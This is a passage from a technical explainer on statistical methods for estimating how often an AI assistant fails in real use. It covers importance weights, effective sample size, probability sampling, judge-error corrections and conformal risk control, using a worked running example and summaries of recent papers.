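times a further factor if the mix within that part also differs. For support conversations in the thinner test, $\alpha$ is 0.2, $\beta$ is 0.005 and $\sigma$ is 0.14, which gives 0.40 points. The support group alone accounts for practically all the uncertainty, so grading thousands more conversations about general work would hardly help.

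### Many variables at once

Weights become more uneven as descriptions become more detailed. Splitting a group never lowers the mean squared weight, though it can leave it unchanged. A standard calculation shows how quickly precision can fall.

Let $d$ numbers describe each conversation. In the sample, each number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the others. In the target population, each number has a mean of 0.5 instead. For a single number, the weight is $w(x) = \exp(0.5x - 0.125)$, and its mean square in the sample is $\exp(0.25)$, or about 1.28. The weight for all $d$ numbers is the product of the separate weights, so the mean squared weight is $\exp(0.25d)$.

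| Numbers per conversation | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 cases are worth | Accuracy of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,790 | 60% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 820 | 79% |
| 20 | 148 | 67 | 87% |
| 40 | 22,000 | Less than 1 | 94% |

The third column is 10,000 divided by the mean squared weight. The last column shows how often the best possible classifier would correctly tell sample cases from target cases in an equal mixture of the two. An accuracy of 94% is a bad sign, because it means that the sample contains almost nothing like a typical target case.

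Text embeddings make this a practical problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. A shift of 0.1 in each of 768 independent numbers would be hard to notice in any one of them, but it would reduce the effective sample size of 10,000 conversations to about five. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, so the loss depends on how well they jointly separate the sample from the target, not just on how many there are.

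Embeddings also record phrasing, language and style, much of which may be unrelated to whether the assistant fails. Little and Vartivarian showed for surveys that weighting by variables unrelated to the outcome reduces precision without removing bias. An evaluator who gives a classifier the entire embedding therefore loses precision for every difference it finds, including the irrelevant ones.

Weights also multiply word by word when researchers reweight one model's replies to stand for another's. Landesberg and Narayan tried this with nearly 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. For three configurations that differed from the logged model, Kish's formula gave an effective sample size between 0.4% and 0.7% of the actual sample. Rerunning the logged model with a different random seed should have given nearly 100%, but it gave 26%, apparently because the computed probabilities of the replies were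 unreliable.

### How many cases are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under conditions that often hold in large problems, about $\exp(D)$ cases are necessary and sufficient for a weighted estimate to be likely to be close to the truth. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight over the target population.

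For the two normal distributions, $D$ is $0.125d$. With 40 numbers per conversation, $\exp(D)$ is about 148, far below the mean squared weight of 22,000. A few enormous weights make the variance this large, but most samples don't contain them, so the typical error is smaller than the variance implies. In that sense, Kish's effective sample size of less than one is too low.

But 148 is the centre of a wide range. Chatterjee and Diaconis allow for the spread of the logarithm of the weight, which has a standard deviation of 3.2 here, so one standard deviation multiplies the required sample size by about 24. Beh and colleagues later showed that, as problems grow harder, the estimate converges to the true value if and only if the weight of a typical target case becomes small compared with $n$. About 9% of the target population has weights above 10,000 with 40 numbers, and 57% does with 80. So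 10,000 cases may be adequate with 40 numbers, but not with 80.

For rare events, both papers restrict the analysis to the target cases in which the event occurs. In the running example, Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives about 575 conversations for the first test and 3,500 for the thinner one. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a safe sample has to be well above them. The 10,000 tested conversations are about 17 times the first figure but only about three times the second.

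Here, Beh and colleagues' condition compares how much one typical failure adds to the estimate with the true rate. In the first test, a support failure adds 0.04 percentage points, or 8% of the true 0.51%. In the thinner test, it adds 0.40 points, or 78%. An evaluator can make the same check on real data by calculating how much the estimate would change if the most heavily weighted group had one more or one fewer failure.

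Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, answer a different question. They calculate a margin of error that holds with a chosen probability for a given sample. If no weight exceeds $M$ and the accepted chance of error is $\delta$, the true rate is at most the weighted estimate plus

$$\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $E[w^2]$ is the mean squared weight. In the first test, with $\delta$ at 0.05, this margin is about 3.1 percentage points, which is useless against a limit of 0.4%. The simple form ignores how rare failures are. The general version of the theorem takes the failure rate into account and can reduce the margin to about 0.43 points.

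Cortes and colleagues also cover weights without a maximum, provided that the mean squared weight is finite. Even when both distributions are normal, it is infinite if the sample's standard deviation is no more than about 71% of the target's. In a synthetic test, they trained a classifier on weighted data. When the sample's standard deviation was 75% of the target's, the classifier's error rate fell quickly as they added data. When it was 30%, the error rate was still near 50% with 5,000 training cases, no better than guessing.

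The two results are complementary. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a threshold on a logarithmic scale but did not try to derive error bounds precise enough for practitioners. Cortes and colleagues give a usable margin, but it may require far more data than a typical sample needs. Both results require the true weights, so neither applies directly to estimated weights.

### When the effective sample size looks healthy

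The observed weights describe only the cases that evaluators happened to draw. Suppose the sampling process draws a support conversation once in 100,000 cases on average, and the rest are split 75 to 25 between general work and students. A test of 10,000 cases then has a 90% chance of containing no support conversations. If it contains none, the remaining weights are 0.67 and 1.2, and Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 9,230. The effective sample size would be about 2.5 if it were calculated from the true mean squared weight, which includes support conversations.

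If the evaluators rescale the weights to add up to 100%, the estimated failure rate is about 0.14%. They would notice an empty group in a table with three rows, but not an empty region among hundreds of embedding coordinates. One clue is that the average weight before rescaling is 0.8 instead of close to 1, because a fifth of the target is missing. A poorly calibrated classifier could hide this clue too.

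Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance has the same flaw. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below it, however far apart the distributions are. That sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem is a warning in principle, but they also give a practical example. They used sets of 100 fair-coin tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small as they increased the sample to a million, and did not reflect the actual error.

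They suggest instead watching the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, with 1% as a possible threshold. This worked in their coin example, but they admit that it can fail when one rarely sampled kind of case makes up half of the target, because every sample without that case looks perfectly balanced. The thinner test in the running example would also pass this check, since each support conversation has only 0.4% of the total weight.

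Landesberg and Narayan ran into this problem in an actual evaluation. They smoothed their extreme weights by making them depend on an AI judge's scores, which raised the effective sample sizes from below 1% of the actual sample to between 82% and 95%. They expected this to make the method work, but averaged over their experiments, the weighted estimates ranked only 47% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to the logged model rarely writing the kinds of reply that the other models typically write, since smoothing cannot supply missing replies. The unreliable probabilities probably contributed too, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure each cause explains.

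An effective size is thus informative mainly when it is low. Even a low value can mislead, because Elvira and colleagues found cases where the formula understated the real precision. In their example of a shifted mean, the formula always overstated the precision, and by more as the shift grew.

### Cheaper weights and their price

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ is the mildest remedy. It keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, and evaluators need to know the weights only up to a constant. It adds a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For rare failures the gain is small. In the first test, the effective sample size rises only from about 2,980 to about 3,000. Dividing by the sum also hides missing parts of the target, as in the example where the average weight was 0.8, so evaluators should check the average weight first.

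Trimming sets a maximum weight. In the thinner test, a cap of 10 instead of 40, followed by normalising, would have these effects:

| | Full weights | Weights capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kish's effective sample size | 1,150 | 6,040 |
| Average estimate (true rate 0.51%) | 0.51% | 0.25% |
| Standard error | 0.40 points | 0.12 points |
| Typical total error | 0.40 points | 0.29 points |

The cap reduces the root-mean-square error, but the capped estimate is usually too low and would typically lead the company to release an assistant that exceeds its limit. Someone who looked only at the effective sample size would miss this problem, because the cap greatly increases it. For a safety claim, an error that usually makes the assistant look safer than it is does more harm than a slightly larger error that is reflected in the reported uncertainty.

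Cortes and colleagues also found little benefit from capping weights in their synthetic task. Capping changed nothing until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then performance got worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights reflect real differences than when they come from estimation errors. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* uses a smoother limit, replacing $w$ with $w/(aw + 1 - a)$, which cannot exceed $1/a$. With $a$ at 0.1, a weight of 40 becomes about 8, so this method would understate support conversations too.

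Using coarser variables is often a better remedy. Cortes and colleagues sorted cases by weight, divided them into bands and gave each case the average weight of its band. Their classifier then learned faster than with the original weights. Evaluators can also drop variables that don't predict failure. Suppose failure in the normal-distribution example depends on only one of the 20 numbers. Weighting by that number alone removes all the bias and, by Kish's formula, gives 10,000 cases an effective sample size of about 7,790, instead of 67 with all 20. If one of the discarded numbers does affect failure, its bias stays in the estimate, and evaluators can't detect it from the weighted sample.

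### Adding a model of the outcome

Evaluators can also train a model to predict failures and use the graded sample to correct it. Let $\hat g(x)$ be the predicted probability of failure. With $N$ ungraded cases from the target and $n$ graded ones from the sample, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\big(y_i - \hat g(x_i)\big).$$

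The first part is the model's average prediction for the target, and the second is the weighted average of its errors. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is correct on average if either the weights or the model is right. If the weights are right, the second part corrects the first on average, however bad the model is. If the model is right, its errors average zero for every kind of case, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

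Suppose, in the thinner test, that the model predicts a failure rate of 1.5% in support conversations instead of the true 2% and gets the other groups right. Its average prediction is 0.41%. The correction adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10 points on average, which brings the estimate to the true 0.51%. If the evaluators also give support conversations a weight of 20 instead of 40, the correction adds only 0.05 points and the estimate is 0.46%. Weighting alone, with the same wrong weight, would have given 0.31%.

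This protects against bias far better than against having too few failures in the sample. If none of the 50 support conversations fails, the correction removes everything the model predicted for that group, and the estimate drops back to about 0.11%. To reduce the variance, the model has to predict which support conversations fail, not just how often they fail as a group. An AI judge that reads the replies could make those predictions, for example.

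When overlap is poor, the weighted correction may add more noise than information. Landesberg and Narayan expected the doubly robust method to do best, but it ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for a simpler method without importance weights. For the simpler method, the researchers adjusted an AI judge's scores to match a small set from a stronger judge, then used the adjusted judge to score new replies from each model. This method requires the adjustment to hold for every model. The adjustment failed for a model that the researchers had told to be unhelpful, overstating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

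### Transport weights and OTROPE

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) keeps the doubly robust structure but replaces the density ratio with weights from optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. It turns each prompt and reply into an embedding, then chooses non-negative weights for the graded cases, summing to 1, so that the weighted cases lie as close as possible to the target cases.

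Without smoothing, each target case's share of the weight goes to the nearest graded case. If 30 of 1,000 target cases have the same nearest graded case, that case receives 3% of the weight. Xiang and colleagues add smoothing, which spreads the weight over several neighbours and speeds up the calculation. The method never divides by a tiny probability, so it avoids one source of exploding weights.

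The method still needs graded cases near the target ones, and it assumes that the predictor makes similar mistakes on texts with similar embeddings. If the nearest graded case is far away, the method uses it anyway, which replaces variance with bias. Its guaranteed rate of improvement also slows as dimension grows. One term in the error shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of graded cases and $d_0$ is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings really vary. When $d_0$ is 10, halving that term takes about 1,000 times as many graded cases. Xiang and colleagues therefore compress the embeddings first, at the risk of losing relevant detail.

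The experiments tested the method on two collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, by estimating how often people preferred a target model's replies to those of its opponents, using human judgements of other models' replies. A group of small language models made the initial predictions. The table gives the average error in percentage points over ten repetitions.

| Target | Weights alone | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | OTROPE |
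|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Arena | 41.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Arena | 27.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 | 27.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, RewardBench 2 | 26.3 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

The weights in the second and third columns came from a classifier. Using them alone gave by far the worst results, which fits the way the variance of importance weights grows with high-dimensional text. OTROPE had the smallest error in every row, and the improvement on Chatbot Arena is clear. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its lead of 2.2 points over the doubly robust estimate could easily be chance, because its error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across repetitions.

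OTROPE doesn't seem to depend on a sophisticated embedding. When Xiang and colleagues replaced theirs with simple word statistics, OTROPE was best or tied for best in three of four comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Their simulations are less persuasive because they gave OTROPE a two-number summary that included the exact direction in which the replies had shifted and on which their quality depended. An evaluator of a real system would not know that direction.

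The experiments also involve a different shift from the one in the running example. Xiang and colleagues assume that prompts always come from the same distribution and only the models' replies differ. The same calculation could align logged prompts with those of a new group of users, but these results don't show how well it would work. They don't involve rare failures either. People preferred one reply or the other in every comparison, whereas the thinner test has on average one support failure to learn from. Even if transport matched the test's 50 support conversations to the target perfectly, those 50 would still have to represent a fifth of all use.

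## Drawing a new labelled sample with known probabilities

When a test has only 50 support conversations, the best remedy is to grade more. If the evaluators drew another 950 at random from all support conversations and graded them, the standard error of the estimated failure rate would fall from 0.40 to about 0.09 percentage points.

Evaluators need to stop reweighting and collect new data when one more failure in the most heavily weighted group would change the decision, as it would in the thinner test. They also need new data if some kind of use has no cases, or if the assistant's failures might have affected which cases were picked, as they do with complaints. Weighting by topic or language can't correct for this selection, but a new random sample avoids it.

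### Why known probabilities remove selection bias

In a probability sample, evaluators give every conversation $i$ in the frame a chance of selection $\pi_i$ above zero and let a random number generator decide. They grade the selected conversations and divide each outcome by its chance:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations in the frame, $S$ is the sample, and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952.

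A failed conversation with a 1 in 40 chance of selection counts as 40 failures if it enters the sample and as none if it doesn't. Over repeated draws it counts as one on average, which is its true contribution. The same holds for every other conversation, so the estimate is right on average whatever the pattern of failures. Evaluators can even base selection on something closely related to failure, as long as they record the selection probabilities. The PRISM simulation, which favoured rejected replies, gave biased averages only because it ignored those probabilities.

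Post-stratification assumes that logged and missing conversations in a cell fail equally often, but a probability sample does not require this assumption within its sampling frame. If a classifier mistakes a support conversation for general work, the conversation is selected with the general-work group's probability, and the estimate remains unbiased, though less precise.

Random selection also compares well with more complex ways of choosing cases. Kawano and colleagues cite research on methods that use other models' past results to pick a small set of benchmark questions. None of these methods consistently beat a random subset when the model being tested was more accurate than those earlier models.

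### Choosing the probabilities

Neyman allocation minimizes variance by sampling each group in proportion to its share of actual use times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a failure rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.032 for general work, 0.045 for students and 0.14 for support. Multiplying these by the usage shares of 50%, 30% and 20% gives a sample of about 28% general work, 23% students and 49% support.

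| 10,000 graded conversations | General work | Students | Support | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, reweighted | 7,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.129 points |
| Simple random sample of actual use | About 5,000 | About 3,000 | About 2,000 | 0.071 points |
| Neyman allocation | 2,800 | 2,300 | 4,900 | 0.057 points |

The last sample is as precise as a simple random sample of about 15,500 conversations. Its weights are also unequal. If the sampling frame holds a million conversations, each sampled support conversation represents 41 and each sampled general-work conversation represents 179. These unequal weights improve precision because the larger ones fall on the group that seldom fails, whereas in the first test they fell on the group that fails most.

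Evaluators don't know the failure rates in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. If they expected support conversations to fail 0.5% of the time instead of 2%, they would grade about 3,300 of them and get a standard error of 0.061 points. They can also estimate the rates from a random pilot sample. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated this two-stage design, giving every case a minimum sampling probability. With 20,000 cases, the variance was 7.6% above the ideal, almost the same as with uniform sampling (7.7%). With 500,000 cases, it was 1.8% above. A pilot is more worthwhile when groups differ as much as in the running example, where sampling in proportion to use has a variance 53% above the ideal.

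The best split for measuring one kind of failure can be poor for measuring another. For example, 2,800 graded general-work conversations may be too few for a company that also wants to know how often the assistant writes faulty code.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. The unit is a view, so each item counts in proportion to how often people see it.

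Each day, Pinterest samples from all items viewed at least once that day. Its safety models give each item a risk score, and the item's sampling weight is its number of views times the score plus a small constant. The constant gives low-scoring items a chance of being selected, and items without a score are assigned a typical one. A language model then labels the sampled items according to a written policy, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy area. Dividing each labelled item's contribution by its selection probability gives the day's estimate and its margin of error.

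Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the language model has to perform well enough on a gold set of items that policy experts have labelled. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the language model cut labelling costs by more than a factor of ten. They also found that the measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on complaints.

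The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers degraded the score in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate while the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. Kish's effective sample size hardly changed, because the loss of precision came from finding fewer violations. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations found.

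In production, the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much precision this added. In the simulation, with 10,000 labels, the score narrowed the intervals by 46%. When the researchers relied on the score too heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample instead of 1.9%, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide because a few items with tiny selection probabilities had enormous weights.

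Random selection doesn't correct the labels. If a grader flags a share $r$ of true failures and a share $f$ of good cases, a true rate $\theta$ appears as

$$r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations. In the running example, general work has a true failure rate of 0.1% but would appear to fail 0.19% of the time. When failures are rare, false alarms matter much more than missed cases, and Pinterest designs its prompts accordingly.

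### Many cheap grades and a few trusted ones

Evaluators can combine a model that grades everything with people who grade a small random sample. Machine learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference. If $g_i$ is the model's grade for conversation $i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i - g_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The trusted labels correct the average of the model's grades, as in the doubly robust estimate, but here evaluators know the selection probabilities rather than estimating them. The result is therefore right on average even if the model is biased, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proves.

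*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. A later refinement, PPI++, multiplies the model's grades by a factor chosen to reduce variance, which matches another survey method, the generalized regression estimator. Evaluators can therefore use existing survey theory on unequal sampling probabilities, allocation and diagnostics.

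The precision of the estimate depends on how much the judge model's errors vary. Suppose the judge grades a million conversations from actual use and people grade a simple random sample of 10,000. The human grades alone give a standard error of 0.071 points.

| Judge model | Share it flags | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of failures, flags 0.2% of good conversations | 0.61% | 0.055 points | 0.049 points |
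| Catches 80% of failures, flags 1% of good conversations | 1.40% | 0.104 points | 0.063 points |

The true rate is 0.51%, and both corrections give that rate on average. But with the second judge, the plain correction is less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge. The tuned version avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight, so it is the safer default.

A correction for the overall average can mislead when evaluators compare two assistants. Suppose the judge understates the old assistant's failure rate by 0.05 points and the new one's by 0.20. If the evaluators pool their labels and add the same correction to both rates, the correction cancels out of the comparison, and the new assistant looks 0.15 points better relative to the old one than it is. Mozer shows that more labels do not reduce this bias, so the evaluators need a separate correction for each assistant.

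### Estimates for small groups

A random sample of 10,000 may contain only a few dozen conversations in a particular language. Kawano and colleagues combine the tuned correction with small area estimation, which survey statisticians developed for groups with few respondents. For each group $i$, the method averages two figures: the direct estimate $z_i$, and a prediction $x_i^\top\beta$ from a regression on traits of the group, such as the judge's average grade. The direct estimate's share of the weight is

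$$\gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the variance of the direct estimate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the groups' true rates around the regression. Suppose a language group has a direct estimate of 3% with a standard error of 1 point, the regression predicts 1.5%, and true rates typically differ from the prediction by 0.5 points. Then $\gamma_i$ is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and the smoothed estimate is 1.8%.

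The researchers tested this on benchmark questions for which they knew every answer. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of question, using a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points with the sampled answers alone. It fell to 7.4 with a prediction based on how many earlier models had answered each question correctly, and to 6.1 with smoothing. It was 5.9 in a version that also used how the question types were grouped into benchmarks. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time.

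Pulling all groups towards a common average barely helped, so most of the gain came from good predictors. With a weak predictor, the plain correction raised the error to 10.6 points. On PRISM, split into 63 combinations of model and conversation type, smoothing cut the typical error in average satisfaction from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a scale of 1 to 100. Smoothing also halved the width of the intervals in the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates.

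Neither test involved rare failures. The method treats each group's variance as known and the direct estimate as roughly normal, an approximation that is least accurate for the smallest groups. If a group has no failures and evaluators work from plain counts, its estimated variance is zero, so the formula gives the direct estimate full weight even though smoothing is most needed there. Evaluators would have to smooth the variances as well or use a model for counts.

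### A judge's error rates in a new population

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Rearranging the formula for label error gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f},$$

where $p$ is the share of conversations that the judge flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this correction still works if failures are more or less common in the new population than in the labelled set. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled set comes from a population with a different failure rate. But their result requires $r$ and $f$ to stay the same, and a judge may find some failures harder to spot than others.

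Suppose evaluators measure the judge's error rates on general work, where it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations. They then apply the judge to actual use, where the true failure rate is 0.51%.

| Average estimate | Judge equally accurate everywhere | Judge catches only half of support failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 0.56% | 0.40% |
| Prediction-powered, labels from general work | 0.47% | 0.31% |
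| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from general work | 0.51% | 0.33% |
| Prediction-powered, labels from a random sample of actual use | 0.51% | 0.51% |

In the last column, both reused corrections put the assistant below the company's 0.4% limit. Ameur and colleagues derive the bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. If the judge's true error rates in the target population are $r^*$ and $f^*$, it is

$$\frac{\theta\,(r^* - r) + (1-\theta)(f^* - f)}{r - f}.$$

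The number of conversations does not appear in it, so grading more of them with the same judge won't help.

In their simulated test of four AI agents, scores corrected with reused error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 runs, and the largest bias was 24.5 percentage points. Random human audits kept the largest bias below 0.3 points. The researchers also cite an earlier analysis of real web agents, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest task records but 18% to 48% among the longest. They didn't rerun that analysis, and other differences between short and long tasks may explain part of the drop.

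Measuring the judge separately for each kind of case takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided cases into 48 kinds. With 600 labels, they could measure the judge only on kinds that made up 21% of the target. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. A random human audit of 12% of the target cases reduced the error to about 2 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem with real answers to biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points. The judge was little better than chance on Gemma's answers,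 and Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when a judge is that inaccurate.

A new model can change a judge's errors even if users ask the same things, because its answers may be longer or written in a style that the judge scores more highly. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking, for each model, whether the judge's average error on trusted labels is zero after calibration. If it isn't, evaluators should recalibrate or give no figure for the level of quality. Pinterest draws its human checks from the same daily sample, which is worth copying because the labels then describe the judge's errors on current content.

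### Failures too rare for an ordinary sample

The rule of three also implies that a random sample needs about $3/p$ cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, where $p$ is the failure rate. That is 30,000 cases if the rate is 1 in 10,000, and 300,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. Estimating the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 failures, which requires about a million cases at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

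Facebook faced this problem before language models could do the labelling. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes policies with violation rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 and only about 1,000 human labels a day for each. On many days the labels included no violations, so the company pooled up to 30 days of labels and reported an upper bound on the violation rate. For a policy with a violation rate of 3 in 10,000, the paper's new methods needed 20,000 to 30,000 labels for a reliable bound. The older method, which resampled the labelled cases, often set the bound too low because it had no violations to resample when the sample contained none.

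Oversampling risky cases makes better use of the labels. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 serious failures, and a classifier flags the 1% it rates riskiest. Evaluators who can grade 10,000 conversations can divide them between flagged and unflagged ones in the best proportion.

| Failures among the flagged 1% | Flagged conversations graded | Standard error (true rate 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
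| No classifier | None | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 80 of 100 | About 1,700 | 0.53 in 10,000 |
| 99 of 100 | About 5,000 | 0.20 in 10,000 |

The few failures that the classifier misses cause much of the remaining uncertainty. In the second row, the evaluators grade about 8,300 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations, so each graded conversation represents about 119. The sample will probably include none of the 20 unflagged failures, but if it includes one, the estimate will more than double.

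Oversampling flagged conversations improves an upper limit even less than it improves the estimate. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 8,300 unflagged conversations gives an upper limit of 3.6 failures per 10,000. A simple random sample of 10,000 with no failures would have given a limit of 3 per 10,000. Oversampling finds more failures and measures their rate more precisely, but it can't rule out kinds of failure that the classifier doesn't recognise.

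*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. The method alters the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, then uses importance weights to estimate the original model's rate. To keep the weights manageable, evaluators can use the altered model for only the start of a reply or blend it with the original. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

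The same work shows why one reply per prompt can be misleading. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its single most predictable reply. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A harmless-looking change to the wording of one request raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about 1 in a million to 19%. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in actual use, where people phrase things in many ways. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments used small models and fixed sets of prompts, not real traffic.

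*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event using only a model's replies. It breaks the event into a chain of less rare ones and, at each stage, generates new prompts near those whose replies were most severe. If 10% of prompts produce replies above a first level of severity, 10% of those exceed a second, and 20% of those reach the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The paper estimates how often models produce extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations.

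This works when severity has a scale, such as length, but not for a failure like revealing a password, which has no milder versions leading up to it. The prompts also come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of words. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how common a behaviour is in use.

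A company could draw prompts at random from its own traffic and apply the method of Angell and colleagues to each one. This would remove most of the chance variation in replies, but not the chance variation in which prompts are drawn. If only one prompt in 100,000 can trigger a given failure, a sample of 10,000 will probably miss it, however thoroughly evaluators study each prompt.

### People outside the frame and people who decline

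A random sample from a log represents only the conversations in that log. When half of the support conversations are missing, even a perfectly drawn and graded sample gives an estimate of 0.34% instead of the true 0.71%. No choice of selection probabilities can correct this, because the missing conversations can't be selected.

The company could use its account list as a wider sampling frame and ask a random sample of the people who opted out for permission to grade some of their past conversations. Some will refuse, and the company won't know each person's chance of agreeing, although it will know their chance of being asked. CVoter's vaccination survey in India had the same weakness.

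An imperfect sample of the missing people can be far better than none. Suppose people agree for 30% of the missing conversations, and the assistant failed in 3% of those and about 4.4% of those where people declined. Using the 3% for the whole missing tenth gives an overall failure rate of 0.61%. That is too low, but much closer to the true 0.71% than the log's 0.34%. Even if the assistant had never failed anyone who declined, the overall rate would be 0.40%, which is at the company's limit.

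## Stating a risk bound for actual users, or declining to

The company in the running example wants to promise that its assistant fails in at most 0.4% of conversations. To do that, it needs an upper limit on the failure rate that still holds when future users differ from the people in the sample. Several methods provide one, but each requires an assumption about how large the difference can be. When nobody can defend that assumption, the evaluators should state a higher limit or none at all.

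### Conformal risk control

Developers can often lower a failure rate by tightening a setting. For example, a second model can give each of the assistant's replies a risk score, and the assistant can send a fixed message in place of any reply that scores above a cutoff. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use graded cases to choose the cutoff so that the failure rate stays below a target.

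Let $\lambda$ be the strictness of the filter, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if conversation $i$ still fails at that strictness and 0 otherwise. With $n$ graded conversations and a target of $\alpha$, the evaluators choose the least strict filter for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The extra 1 treats the next conversation as a failure, whatever happens in it. With 10,000 graded conversations and a target of 0.4%, the filter may let through up to 39 failures. If $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen strictness, the theorem says that

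$$E\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha ,$$

so the next conversation fails with a probability of at most $\alpha$. This requires that a stricter filter never causes a failure, that the strictest filter is safe enough, and that all $n+1$ conversations are exchangeable.

To see why it works, imagine that the evaluators could grade the next conversation too, and chose the least strict filter that keeps the failure rate among all $n+1$ at or below $\alpha$. Call its strictness $\lambda'$. The real filter is at least as strict, because the evaluators assumed the worst about the next conversation when they chose it. It therefore lets through no failure that $\lambda'$ would have stopped. Now suppose we know all $n+1$ conversations but not their order. The order does not affect $\lambda'$, and exchangeability makes the next conversation equally likely to be any of them, so

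$$E\big[L_{n+1}(\lambda') \mid \text{the unordered set}\big] = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\lambda') \le \alpha .$$

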